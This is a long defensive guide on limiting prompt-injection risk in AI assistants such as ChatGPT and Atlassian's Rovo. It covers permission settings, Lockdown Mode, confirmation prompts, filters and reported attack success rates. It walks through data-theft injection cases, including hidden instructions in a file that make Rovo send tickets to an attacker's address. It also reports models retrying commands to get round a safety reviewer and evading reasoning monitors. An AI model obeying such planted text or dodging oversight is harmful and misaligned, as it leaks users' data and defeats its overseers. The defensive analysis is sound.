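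A provider may reasonably decline to publish a map of its internal systems, since an attacker could use it. It can still say when it last used two accounts to test the separation between them, whether an outside firm repeated the test, and what happens after a change to a shared service. If it can't answer those questions, the administrator has no good reason to assume that data will stay within one account, and should be more cautious about which apps and files employees let the assistant use.

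## Setting permissions, confirmations and restricted modes

Users and administrators can't inspect a provider's internal services, but they can limit what a hijacked session could take and which ordinary routes it could use. Some settings remove a capability, so ChatGPT can't use it even if the model tries. Others keep it but make ChatGPT ask the user first. Asking first keeps more features available, but it depends on the user noticing a bad request.

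| Setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Default | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an app | New access through that connection | Data already in chats, files and memories | Most apps need the user to sign in first | No help with that app |
| Turning off an app's write actions | Sending, sharing or deleting through the app | Reading, and routes out that aren't app actions | Depends on the plan and the app | The user does those steps herself |
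| Turning off automatic use | Reading from the app in unrelated chats | Chats in which the user selects the app | Automatic use was on when OpenAI launched its Google connectors | The user selects apps for each task |
| Approving apps for a workspace | Apps that nobody has approved | Whatever the approved apps can do | On in ChatGPT Business, a selected set in new Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Employees wait for a review |
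| "Always ask" | App requests that the user refuses | Requests she approves by mistake, and routes that aren't app actions | Off | Several interruptions in one task |

OpenAI lets administrators offer a plugin for installation, install it for everyone or disable it, but these choices don't determine what the plugin's apps may do. OpenAI tells administrators to review the apps and their permissions separately. Administrators can't restrict every app to reading, because some apps don't support what OpenAI calls "Action control". They can only allow or withhold such an app as a whole, and can't control how ChatGPT handles actions the app gains later.

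The table uses OpenAI's names. Users of Claude, Gemini or Copilot can ask the same questions about each setting in those products, starting with whether it removes a capability or only adds a confirmation prompt.

### When ChatGPT asks for approval

Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose when ChatGPT asks for permission to use connected apps, according to OpenAI's notes for developers. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from an app or changes anything in it. With "Allow read actions", it reads without asking but asks before making changes. With the default, "Allow low-risk actions", the decision depends on how OpenAI rates the risk of each action, and ChatGPT may ask about a higher-risk action or refuse it. For eligible apps or accounts, OpenAI also offers "Allow all actions", which it says carries elevated risk.

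Some workspaces may show different names for these settings: "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". eSecurity Planet recommends "Always ask" and describes it as requiring approval before an app performs an action, which a reader could take to mean changes only. OpenAI's description also includes reading, and requiring approval for reading is more valuable for preventing data theft than requiring it for changes.

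An administrator can set one level for the whole workspace and a different one for a particular app. A strict level for Gmail and a looser one for a public train timetable would make sense, since the timetable holds nothing private.

### Why reading often needs no approval

There are good reasons to let an assistant read without asking. Reading doesn't change the mailbox, whereas nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Assistants also read far more often than they write. And since the office worker is allowed to read her own mail, asking whether ChatGPT may read it for her can seem redundant.

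Prompt injection undermines that last reason, because the assistant may be reading for someone other than the user. To steal an email, a hijacked assistant has to read it and then transfer it. Most of the transfers described so far used an image's address, a link, a name lookup or the metadata of a software package, rather than an action in an app. If a user chooses "Allow read actions", an attacker can complete this kind of theft without ChatGPT asking her anything. With "Always ask", the victim in Check Point's September demonstration should have seen a request before ChatGPT read her Gmail. That would have been her only chance to stop the theft, because sending the result through the package service required no approval.

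Reading from an app can also send data out. To search an outside app, ChatGPT has to send it a query, which the app's developer receives. If an injected instruction adds the worker's salary to a hotel search, the developer learns her salary, although nothing in the app has changed. In its white paper on app security, OpenAI tells organisations to treat any data sent to a custom app's server as shared externally. The paper also states that write operations in custom apps are designed to always require the user's confirmation, but the hotel search isn't a write operation.

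Sometimes the person who built a tool decides which requests count as harmless. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, the builder of a custom GPT with Actions could mark each request to an outside service as consequential or not. ChatGPT treated unmarked requests as inconsequential if they used GET, the standard web method for fetching data, and as consequential otherwise. For inconsequential requests, it showed the user an "always allow" button.

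One participant reported being able to mark a request as inconsequential even though it was of a kind normally used to send data. The thread is undated, so OpenAI may have changed the rule since. If it still applies, a hostile builder can give users the option to always allow requests that send data to the builder's server. The office worker should therefore not choose "always allow" in a GPT made by a stranger, even if the current request looks innocent.

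### What happens when requests keep coming

In the forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user describes the kind of repeated requests that Miyamura expected people to tire of. He uses ChatGPT to maintain his project plans in Notion, an app for notes and databases. ChatGPT asks for confirmation whenever it updates a page's properties, such as a task's status or estimate, and he says he approves every time.

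His post suggests he was annoyed, but he wasn't necessarily careless. If every request matched what he had asked for, he was right to approve them all. Judging how well confirmations protect people requires knowing how often people approve requests that don't match their task. Neither this user nor Miyamura provides that figure.

Still, the requests add up. If the office worker chose "Always ask" and gave ChatGPT 20 tasks a day, each needing three approvals, she would answer 60 requests a day, or about 13,000 in a working year of 220 days. If one of them came from an attacker, she would have to notice it among thousands of similar, harmless ones.

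An administrator can reduce the number of confirmation requests by removing actions that nobody needs, because ChatGPT doesn't have to ask about an action it can't take. The remaining requests then stand out more. Allowing all reading without confirmation would reduce the number further, but it would also remove the only request that could stop a hijacked session from reading the old salary negotiation. That trade is reasonable for an app that holds nothing confidential but poor for a mailbox.

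The Notion user suggested some compromises, including a standing approval for chosen pages and a 30-minute approval for all property updates. The approval for chosen pages is safer. An injected instruction could still damage those pages, but ChatGPT would have to ask before changing any others. With the 30-minute approval, an injected instruction could make ChatGPT alter properties throughout the user's plans without asking until the approval expired.

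### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that removes many routes at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts in June. The mode is off unless a user or administrator turns it on, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

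| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; image generation still works |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing pane | The user can't give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them; the user can still upload them |
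| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Network access unchanged |

OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning that software applies them regardless of the model's output, which is an advantage over training the model to refuse. Because ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages in this mode, ZombieAgent's ready-made links should send no request to the attacker's server. Turning off Deep Research blocks the route ShadowLeak used, and not displaying images from the web blocks the one AgentFlayer used.

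The mode doesn't keep hostile text away from the model. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that changes ChatGPT's answer. Because memory stays on, an attacker could also try to plant an instruction there for later. OpenAI says data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Check Point's escape from ChatGPT's web previews was one such technique. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention the code container's internal services, so users can't assume the mode would have closed the September channel.

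Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps depends on the type of account. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* explains that on a personal account, the mode blocks live access and changes, but ChatGPT can still use app data that it has already synchronised. In a managed workspace, the mode doesn't automatically disable apps, because the administrator chooses which ones members keep. An employee in Lockdown Mode may therefore have live access to Gmail when a user of a personal account doesn't. If an administrator assigns the mode without reviewing the apps, members can keep live access that they don't need.

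OpenAI gives administrators a rough ranking for that review. It advises against enabling any action, even reading, in an app the organisation doesn't trust. It also advises against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result, as when the assistant posts to a Slack channel that outside partners can read. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it can give the assistant sensitive data that then leaks by another route.

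Someone with a personal account can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is convenient when a task needs a live web page. But an attacker who hijacks an answer could use it to tell the user that her request will work only with the mode off. She should decide whether to turn it off before the chat contains anyone else's text. In a managed workspace, the administrator sets the mode through a role, and a restriction in that role applies even if another of the member's roles allows the feature.

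The mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful for people who rely on it for research. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that the mode also can't run alongside Developer Mode. One commentator quoted in the article inferred from the mode's existence that ordinary ChatGPT can't fully block a determined attempt at theft. The inference is fair, since OpenAI itself says some network features bring risks the industry hasn't fully addressed.

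OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its browser Atlas, and Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the setting that gives the assistant internet access, with an explanation of what changes and what could go wrong. The label warns users but does not block the feature. OpenAI plans to remove it from a feature once it considers the safeguards good enough for general use. A missing label therefore reflects OpenAI's judgement about ordinary users, which may not suit a company with unusually sensitive files.

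Outside Lockdown Mode, users depend more heavily on OpenAI's checks on image addresses and altered links. These checks require no decisions from users and inconvenience them very little, but AgentFlayer and ZombieAgent got past them. An assistant that opens any address the model writes is more vulnerable, as a finding about another company's product showed in August 2026.

### Rovo and the web search switch

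Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. Administrators can stop it from searching the web. A post on Atlassian's community site claimed that disabling web search for the organisation would also keep Rovo from contacting outside sites, saying that agents would "stay strictly internal".

In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrates an attack in which a user uploads a guide to organising a backlog of tasks and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. A hidden injection in the guide makes Rovo search Jira and Confluence, add what it finds to the attacker's web address and open that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in the website's log. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and if the user returns to the chat later,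 she sees only sensible suggestions for her tickets.

The attack worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation. Rovo had one tool for searching and another for opening the pages that a search returned, and the setting disabled only the first. Nothing stopped the second tool from opening an address that the model had just composed. PromptArmor noted that Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which could leak data too, but didn't demonstrate a full attack on Rovo through images.

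PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and two days later Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number. PromptArmor wrote again in June and July. It says that when it published on 5 August, it had heard nothing more and Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the finding rested on PromptArmor's report alone and that nobody had confirmed a fix by 8 August. It also questioned PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", because the user has to give Rovo the file and make a request.

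Another firm, Varonis, had found a different way to make Rovo send data out. An attacker could put instructions into a link to Rovo, and if a signed-in user clicked it, Rovo followed the instructions with that user's permissions. Atlassian fixed this flaw on 8 July, before PromptArmor published, but neither firm said in its disclosure whether the fix affected the attack through files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Atlassian's catalogue connects Rovo to more than 50 platforms, so a user's permissions may extend well beyond Jira.

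Atlassian's current *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two switches. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. Both are on by default, and search requires web access. Turning off search alone may leave Rovo able to open pages, so an administrator who wants to block PromptArmor's route should turn off web access. PromptArmor reports testing only the search switch, so its result doesn't show whether turning off web access stops the attack. Atlassian also warns that a connected tool may still work when web access is off.

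Blocking Rovo in one app may also fail to protect that app's data. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* explains that Rovo's search and chat remain available on a site while any app in the Jira family has Rovo enabled, and that if AI is active for any app on a site, Atlassian's AI features can use data from every app there. If an administrator blocks Rovo in Confluence to protect confidential documents, employees lose the AI features inside Confluence, but Rovo may still be able to read those documents from Jira. The administrator therefore also has to restrict who can open them.

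### Testing the capability

A setting's name may describe something narrower than what an administrator wants to prevent. Turning off "web search", for example, may leave other tools in the session able to send requests to an address the model chose, and data can be stolen through those requests. An administrator should therefore write down the capability to be blocked in plain words, such as "open an outside address", and test for it after changing the setting.

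To test Rovo, the administrator needs only a web page on a server whose log they can read. They switch off web search, give Rovo the page's address in a chat and ask it to open the page. They then try again with the address in an uploaded file, and once more asking Rovo to add a harmless word to the address. If any of these requests appears in the server's log, Rovo can still reach outside sites.

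The administrator should rely on the log, not Rovo's reply. An empty log is only partial reassurance, because the model may have declined this time and might comply with a differently worded request. The administrator should therefore ask the provider whether the setting removes the tool or only tells the model not to use it, and repeat the test when the product changes.

An administrator can test approvals the same way before relying on "Always ask", by asking ChatGPT to search a test mailbox for a particular word and checking whether the approval request shows that word. If it does, a user can recognise a search she didn't ask for. If the request says only that ChatGPT wants to use Gmail, she can't tell a search for today's mail from a search for her salary.

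### Two policies for the office worker

Suppose the office worker's administrator is choosing between two policies for the worker's managed workspace. The cautious policy assigns her a Lockdown Mode role and sets approvals to "Always ask". It allows only read actions in Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and disables the travel app. The permissive policy keeps all four apps, including their write actions, leaves approvals at "Allow low-risk actions" and doesn't use Lockdown Mode.

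Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail", and the model follows an instruction in one of the twenty emails to find her old salary negotiation and send it out. Under the cautious policy, ChatGPT asks before its first search, which she expects. It asks again before searching for her salary, and she can refuse. Under the permissive policy, if OpenAI rates both searches as low-risk, ChatGPT runs them without asking.

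| What the attacker attempts | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search her old mail | Only if she approves the request | Yes, if OpenAI rates the search as low-risk |
| Email the result to an outsider | No, the action is off | Depends on OpenAI's rating and on her answer if ChatGPT asks |
| Put the result in an image or a link that ChatGPT opens | Lockdown Mode is designed to prevent it | Only if it gets past OpenAI's checks |
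| Share or delete a Drive file | No, the actions are off | Depends on OpenAI's rating and on her answer if ChatGPT asks |
| Use a route nobody knows about yet | Possible, with whatever the session already holds | Possible, with everything ChatGPT can read unasked |
| Plant an instruction in memory | Possible, unless the administrator turns memory off | Possible |
| Give her a false summary | Possible | Possible |

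Under the cautious policy, she has to approve several requests each morning, write her own replies and calendar entries, and do without Deep Research. When she looks something up, ChatGPT may give her an old version of the page. If she finds this intolerable, she may start using a personal ChatGPT account for work, where her administrator can't see which apps she connects.

The administrator can relax some of these restrictions without opening the whole mailbox to an attacker. She could allow calendar changes if nobody outside the company can see her calendar and the change can't send an invitation to an outsider. She could also allow ChatGPT to write draft replies if drafting and sending are separate actions in the mail app. She would then read each draft and send it herself from Gmail.

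Neither policy protects her from a false summary, because ChatGPT can produce one just by reading the hostile email and answering her. If she reads in a summary that a supplier has changed its bank details or a deadline has moved, she should open the original message and confirm the change with the sender by another route before acting on it.

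## Judging trained resistance and filters

Permissions and restricted modes limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but they don't make a hijacking less likely. Users depend on the provider to reduce that likelihood. The provider can train the model to rank instructions by their source, mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it, and run separate classifiers that look for attacks. Each defence stops some attacks but not all. Administrators have to judge how much protection these defences give largely from published attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a given test, and one model can have very different rates in different tests.

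### Training the model to rank instructions

A model that applies OpenAI's ranking of message roles would summarise an email without obeying a hidden instruction in it, such as one to search for the office worker's salary negotiation.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. It compared a language model without such training to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine, because a stranger's text has as much power as the developer's. Modern operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and the training was meant to do something similar for instructions.

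According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original method had three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions. The paper's own method uses five levels and penalises a violation more heavily if it overrides an instruction near the top. The heavier penalty makes sense for an assistant with connected apps, because an email that overrides the provider's safety rules can do more harm than one that changes the format of a summary.

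Training of this kind depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that labelling is a security requirement, because the model has learned to give more influence to anything with a privileged label. Wang and colleagues found that an undocumented option in ChatGPT's apps let an app's message carry the same rank as the provider's own instructions. Better training wouldn't fix that fault and could make it worse, because a model that applied the ranking perfectly would obey the app.

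OpenAI now generates much of its training material automatically. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models and find their weaknesses before release. OpenAI uses this model's attacks to train new models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

### Marking untrusted text

The provider's software can identify an email as coming from Gmail, and it can make the source more obvious to the model by changing the email's text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, marking adds a signal throughout it, and encoding rewrites all of it in a form the model has to decode.

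With marking, an email that reads "Lunch is at noon" might reach the model as "Lunch^is^at^noon". The system message would tell the model to read text with this sign between the words but not to follow any instructions in it. An attacker might end a delimited passage early by imitating the closing delimiter, but can't do this to a marked passage because the software marks every word.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of a version of spotlighting on Gemini. The software inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This made Gemini less likely to follow injected instructions and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. But the researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking the attack's wording into unfamiliar pieces, and they expected it to work less well in some languages.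 If that explanation is right, spotlighting doesn't necessarily help the model identify where a text came from, and an attacker may be able to find wording that still works with the tokens inserted.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with carefully written system prompts and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Users of a hosted assistant can't normally see whether the software has marked a text, so they have to judge spotlighting by its results.

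### Classifiers that inspect text and actions

A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether something is an attack. It can inspect the email before the assistant reads it, a tool call before the software runs it, or the answer before the user's browser displays it.

Hostile emails are hard to detect because honest emails also contain instructions, such as "Please send me the budget by Friday." A filter strict enough to catch every hostile email would also block many harmless ones. If the worker receives twenty harmless emails a day on 220 working days, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would block 44 of them a year. Microsoft's filter made the opposite mistake in EchoLeak, when it let through a hostile email that looked like a request to the employee.

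A classifier can compare each tool call with the user's request. A search for salary messages doesn't obviously follow from "summarise today's mail", even if the email that caused it looks innocent. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second model can block certain commands that would run outside the isolated environment.

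A block is less useful if the assistant tries to get round it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. The test measured how the models responded to a refusal, so it doesn't show how many hostile actions Auto-review would catch.

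OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use, including the reasoning behind it, for signs that the model is acting against its intended purpose. But OpenAI found that Astra put less incriminating information into its reasoning than Sol did, and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. OpenAI gave those instructions itself, so the result doesn't establish that a hostile email could make Astra evade them. It is still a good reason to check Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.

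### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve such defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program that took no account of the defence.

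Nasr and colleagues instead tried attack texts on the defended model repeatedly, scoring each result and using the score to choose the next text. In some tests, a program calculated promising changes from the model's internals. In others, a language model learned to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, or a search program kept the best attempts and varied them. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

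Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks while the text those tools return contains hostile instructions. AgentDojo includes fixed attacks, which Nasr and colleagues could compare with attacks adapted to each defence. The two rows below marked as jailbreaks cover users trying to make a model break its provider's rules, not prompt injection.

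| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Over 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompting | RPO, an optimised safety prompt | 96% and 98% with two methods (jailbreaks) |
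| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% (jailbreaks) |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

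The hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the salary search appears in both runs, the office worker's request can't have caused it, so the email probably did. Nasr and colleagues got past this check with attacks that took effect only in the first run.

Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. A provider that tests only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

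These percentages don't predict how often a stranger's email would hijack ChatGPT. The attackers had ample computing power, and their search program had access to each filter's confidence score that a text was hostile. Someone attacking a hosted assistant wouldn't normally have that score, and the provider might notice the repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, without considering the resources needed. They also warn against comparing the defences, because the tests differed. Their results show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

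Based on experience with image recognition, Nasr and colleagues expect training to work better when the attacks keep improving as the model learns. Even then, they expect it to protect only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is closer to this approach than MetaSecAlign's training was, so the 96% result for MetaSecAlign doesn't show that Astra would do as badly.

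### Five success rates for one model

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a success rate depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the model's results against GPT-Red. Two more results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition on hidden attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one, and the Astra system card contains the other. The last result comes from an OpenAI test in which the model found a message board with planted instructions, such as requests to disclose private information.

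| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injection | Share of attacks that succeeded | About 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average share of attacks that succeeded | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, quoted by Schneier on Security | At least one success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, in the Astra system card | At least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
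| Planted message board | Share of runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is not an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 also differ for this reason. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in a Gray Swan benchmark.

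A fixed set of strong attacks is not an adaptive test, and "adaptive" can mean different things. PYMNTS uses it for a test in which Anthropic's attacker combined several known techniques and succeeded 1% of the time. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study also adjusted their attacks to each defence. A reader should therefore find out what the attackers knew about the defence and whether they could learn from failed attempts.

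A model's resistance also varies with the tools it uses. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The coding result would be of little use to the office worker, who needs to know how the assistant behaves with mail and files.

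OpenAI has dropped "Connectors", a published evaluation that sounds close to her situation, because recent models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. As VentureBeat pointed out about the GPT-5.5 system card, the test covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew. She could therefore infer little from a near-perfect score about how a model would handle a new attack on her Gmail connection.

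The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. StruQ tested whether an attacker could make a model print a particular phrase, which takes one step. To steal the email about the salary negotiation, an attacker has to make the assistant find it and send it out, and either step can fail. A low rate for theft may also leave out attacks that only falsify a summary. Whether the assistant's answer concealed the attack has to be measured separately.

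Some figures that sound relevant come from tests without an attacker. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of cases, even with a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The tests were difficult because instructions were ambiguous and permissions were complicated. The figure is useful for assessing the risk of accidental leaks, but it isn't a success rate for prompt injection.

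An attack success rate is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows which safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests where Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone using a product with those safeguards. A company that builds its own assistant on the same model may see a rate closer to the higher figure.

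### What a small rate means over many attempts

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. Suppose they make 200 attempts, and each has a 0.5% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attack attempts are not independent. If they were, Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt would imply about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated failures suggest that the attacker is facing a hard one.

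In an extreme case, an average rate of 0.5% could mean that one company in 200 has a setup that always fails, while the other 199 never fail. An attacker would succeed against that one company on the first attempt, and repeated attempts against the others would not work. The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance with the 200th email than with the first.

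A tester who sees no successful attacks in 300 independent trials can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At this confidence level, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes some 3,000 trials without a success.

A model that blocked every attack in a test of 300 trials could still have a true attack success rate of 1%, which would give an attacker with 200 independent attempts about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit from those 300 trials also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so it may not hold for a new kind of attack.

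### Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

The Gray Swan benchmark, a useful outside check, contains 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. This is a large improvement on a demanding test, but it is much less reassuring than the 99.79% figure suggests. Astra was tested with its safeguards on, so its result reflects those safeguards as well as the model.

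Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 in every prompt injection test included, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant. But the system card warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of hostile text.

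According to Schneier on Security, Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the shortcut above, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind.

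SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 2026) describes an attack that reportedly got past the protections in Anthropic's coding assistant 80% of the time, which suggests that such limits matter in practice. The report is a machine-written summary of a post on Willison's site. The attack targeted a coding assistant, not a browser, so it doesn't contradict the browser result.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different publications, and Sol's rates of 20.0% and 27.0% show that the tests or their settings differed. The figures therefore do not establish that Claude is four times as safe. The order of models can also change between tests. Sol was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's indirect tests, but less vulnerable in the results quoted by Schneier on Security. Someone choosing between assistants would need to test both with the same apps,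 attacks and safeguards.

### Why a falling rate is not a solution

The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic had called it "far from a solved problem" when it introduced Opus 4.5. Both companies have since reported much better results, but these don't refute the earlier statements, because attacks can become much less successful and still sometimes work. Solving the problem in this sense means making the attack impossible, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

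The improvement still matters to users. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 for an even chance of success at Sol's rate of 3.77%, and about 330 at Astra's 0.21%. A careless attacker might give up before making 330 attempts, and a provider has more chances to notice a persistent one. Most people would be right to prefer the more resistant model, though neither is guaranteed to resist an attack.

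If an assistant can read the office worker's whole mailbox and send messages, one successful attack email may reveal her salary negotiation. Her administrator should therefore keep the restrictions on what the assistant can access and where it can send data, even if attacks on the model very rarely succeed, or look for a design such as CaMeL, which uses software outside the model to limit the influence of untrusted text.

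## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Designs such as CaMeL assume that a hostile email will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. An attacker can't get past these limits with better wording, because the software applies them without interpreting the email. The limits also make the assistant complete fewer tasks or ask the user for help more often.

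### Two rules for judging a design

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one assistant all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Providers usually respond to a reported data theft by closing the route it used, but they can't do this for every set of tools a user might combine. Willison therefore advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely.

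This advice is very strict for a mailbox. Gmail alone holds private data, brings in strangers' text and can send mail, so the worker would have to disconnect it or remove every way of sending data out. The advice is also too loose to prevent sabotage, which doesn't require sending data out. It is easy to misapply, too. Before Check Point found the DNS route, a careful user could have concluded that ChatGPT's code container had no way to send data out.

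Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers sabotage as well. It allows an assistant at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An assistant may have all three only if a person approves its actions or there is some other reliable way to supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

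Meta's example is a mail assistant. It could follow the rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each option has problems for the office worker. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email with the hostile text still in it, and an assistant without private data can't read her mailbox. Limiting recipients to her own company would prevent most direct theft by email, but an attacker could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment.

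The rule is too loose when a session has no sensitive access but can still cause harm. Meta accepts a research assistant that reads untrusted web pages and fills in forms on any site, provided it has little private information. A hostile page could make that assistant post spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation in the assistant's answer, and that a user may approve a bad action without checking it.

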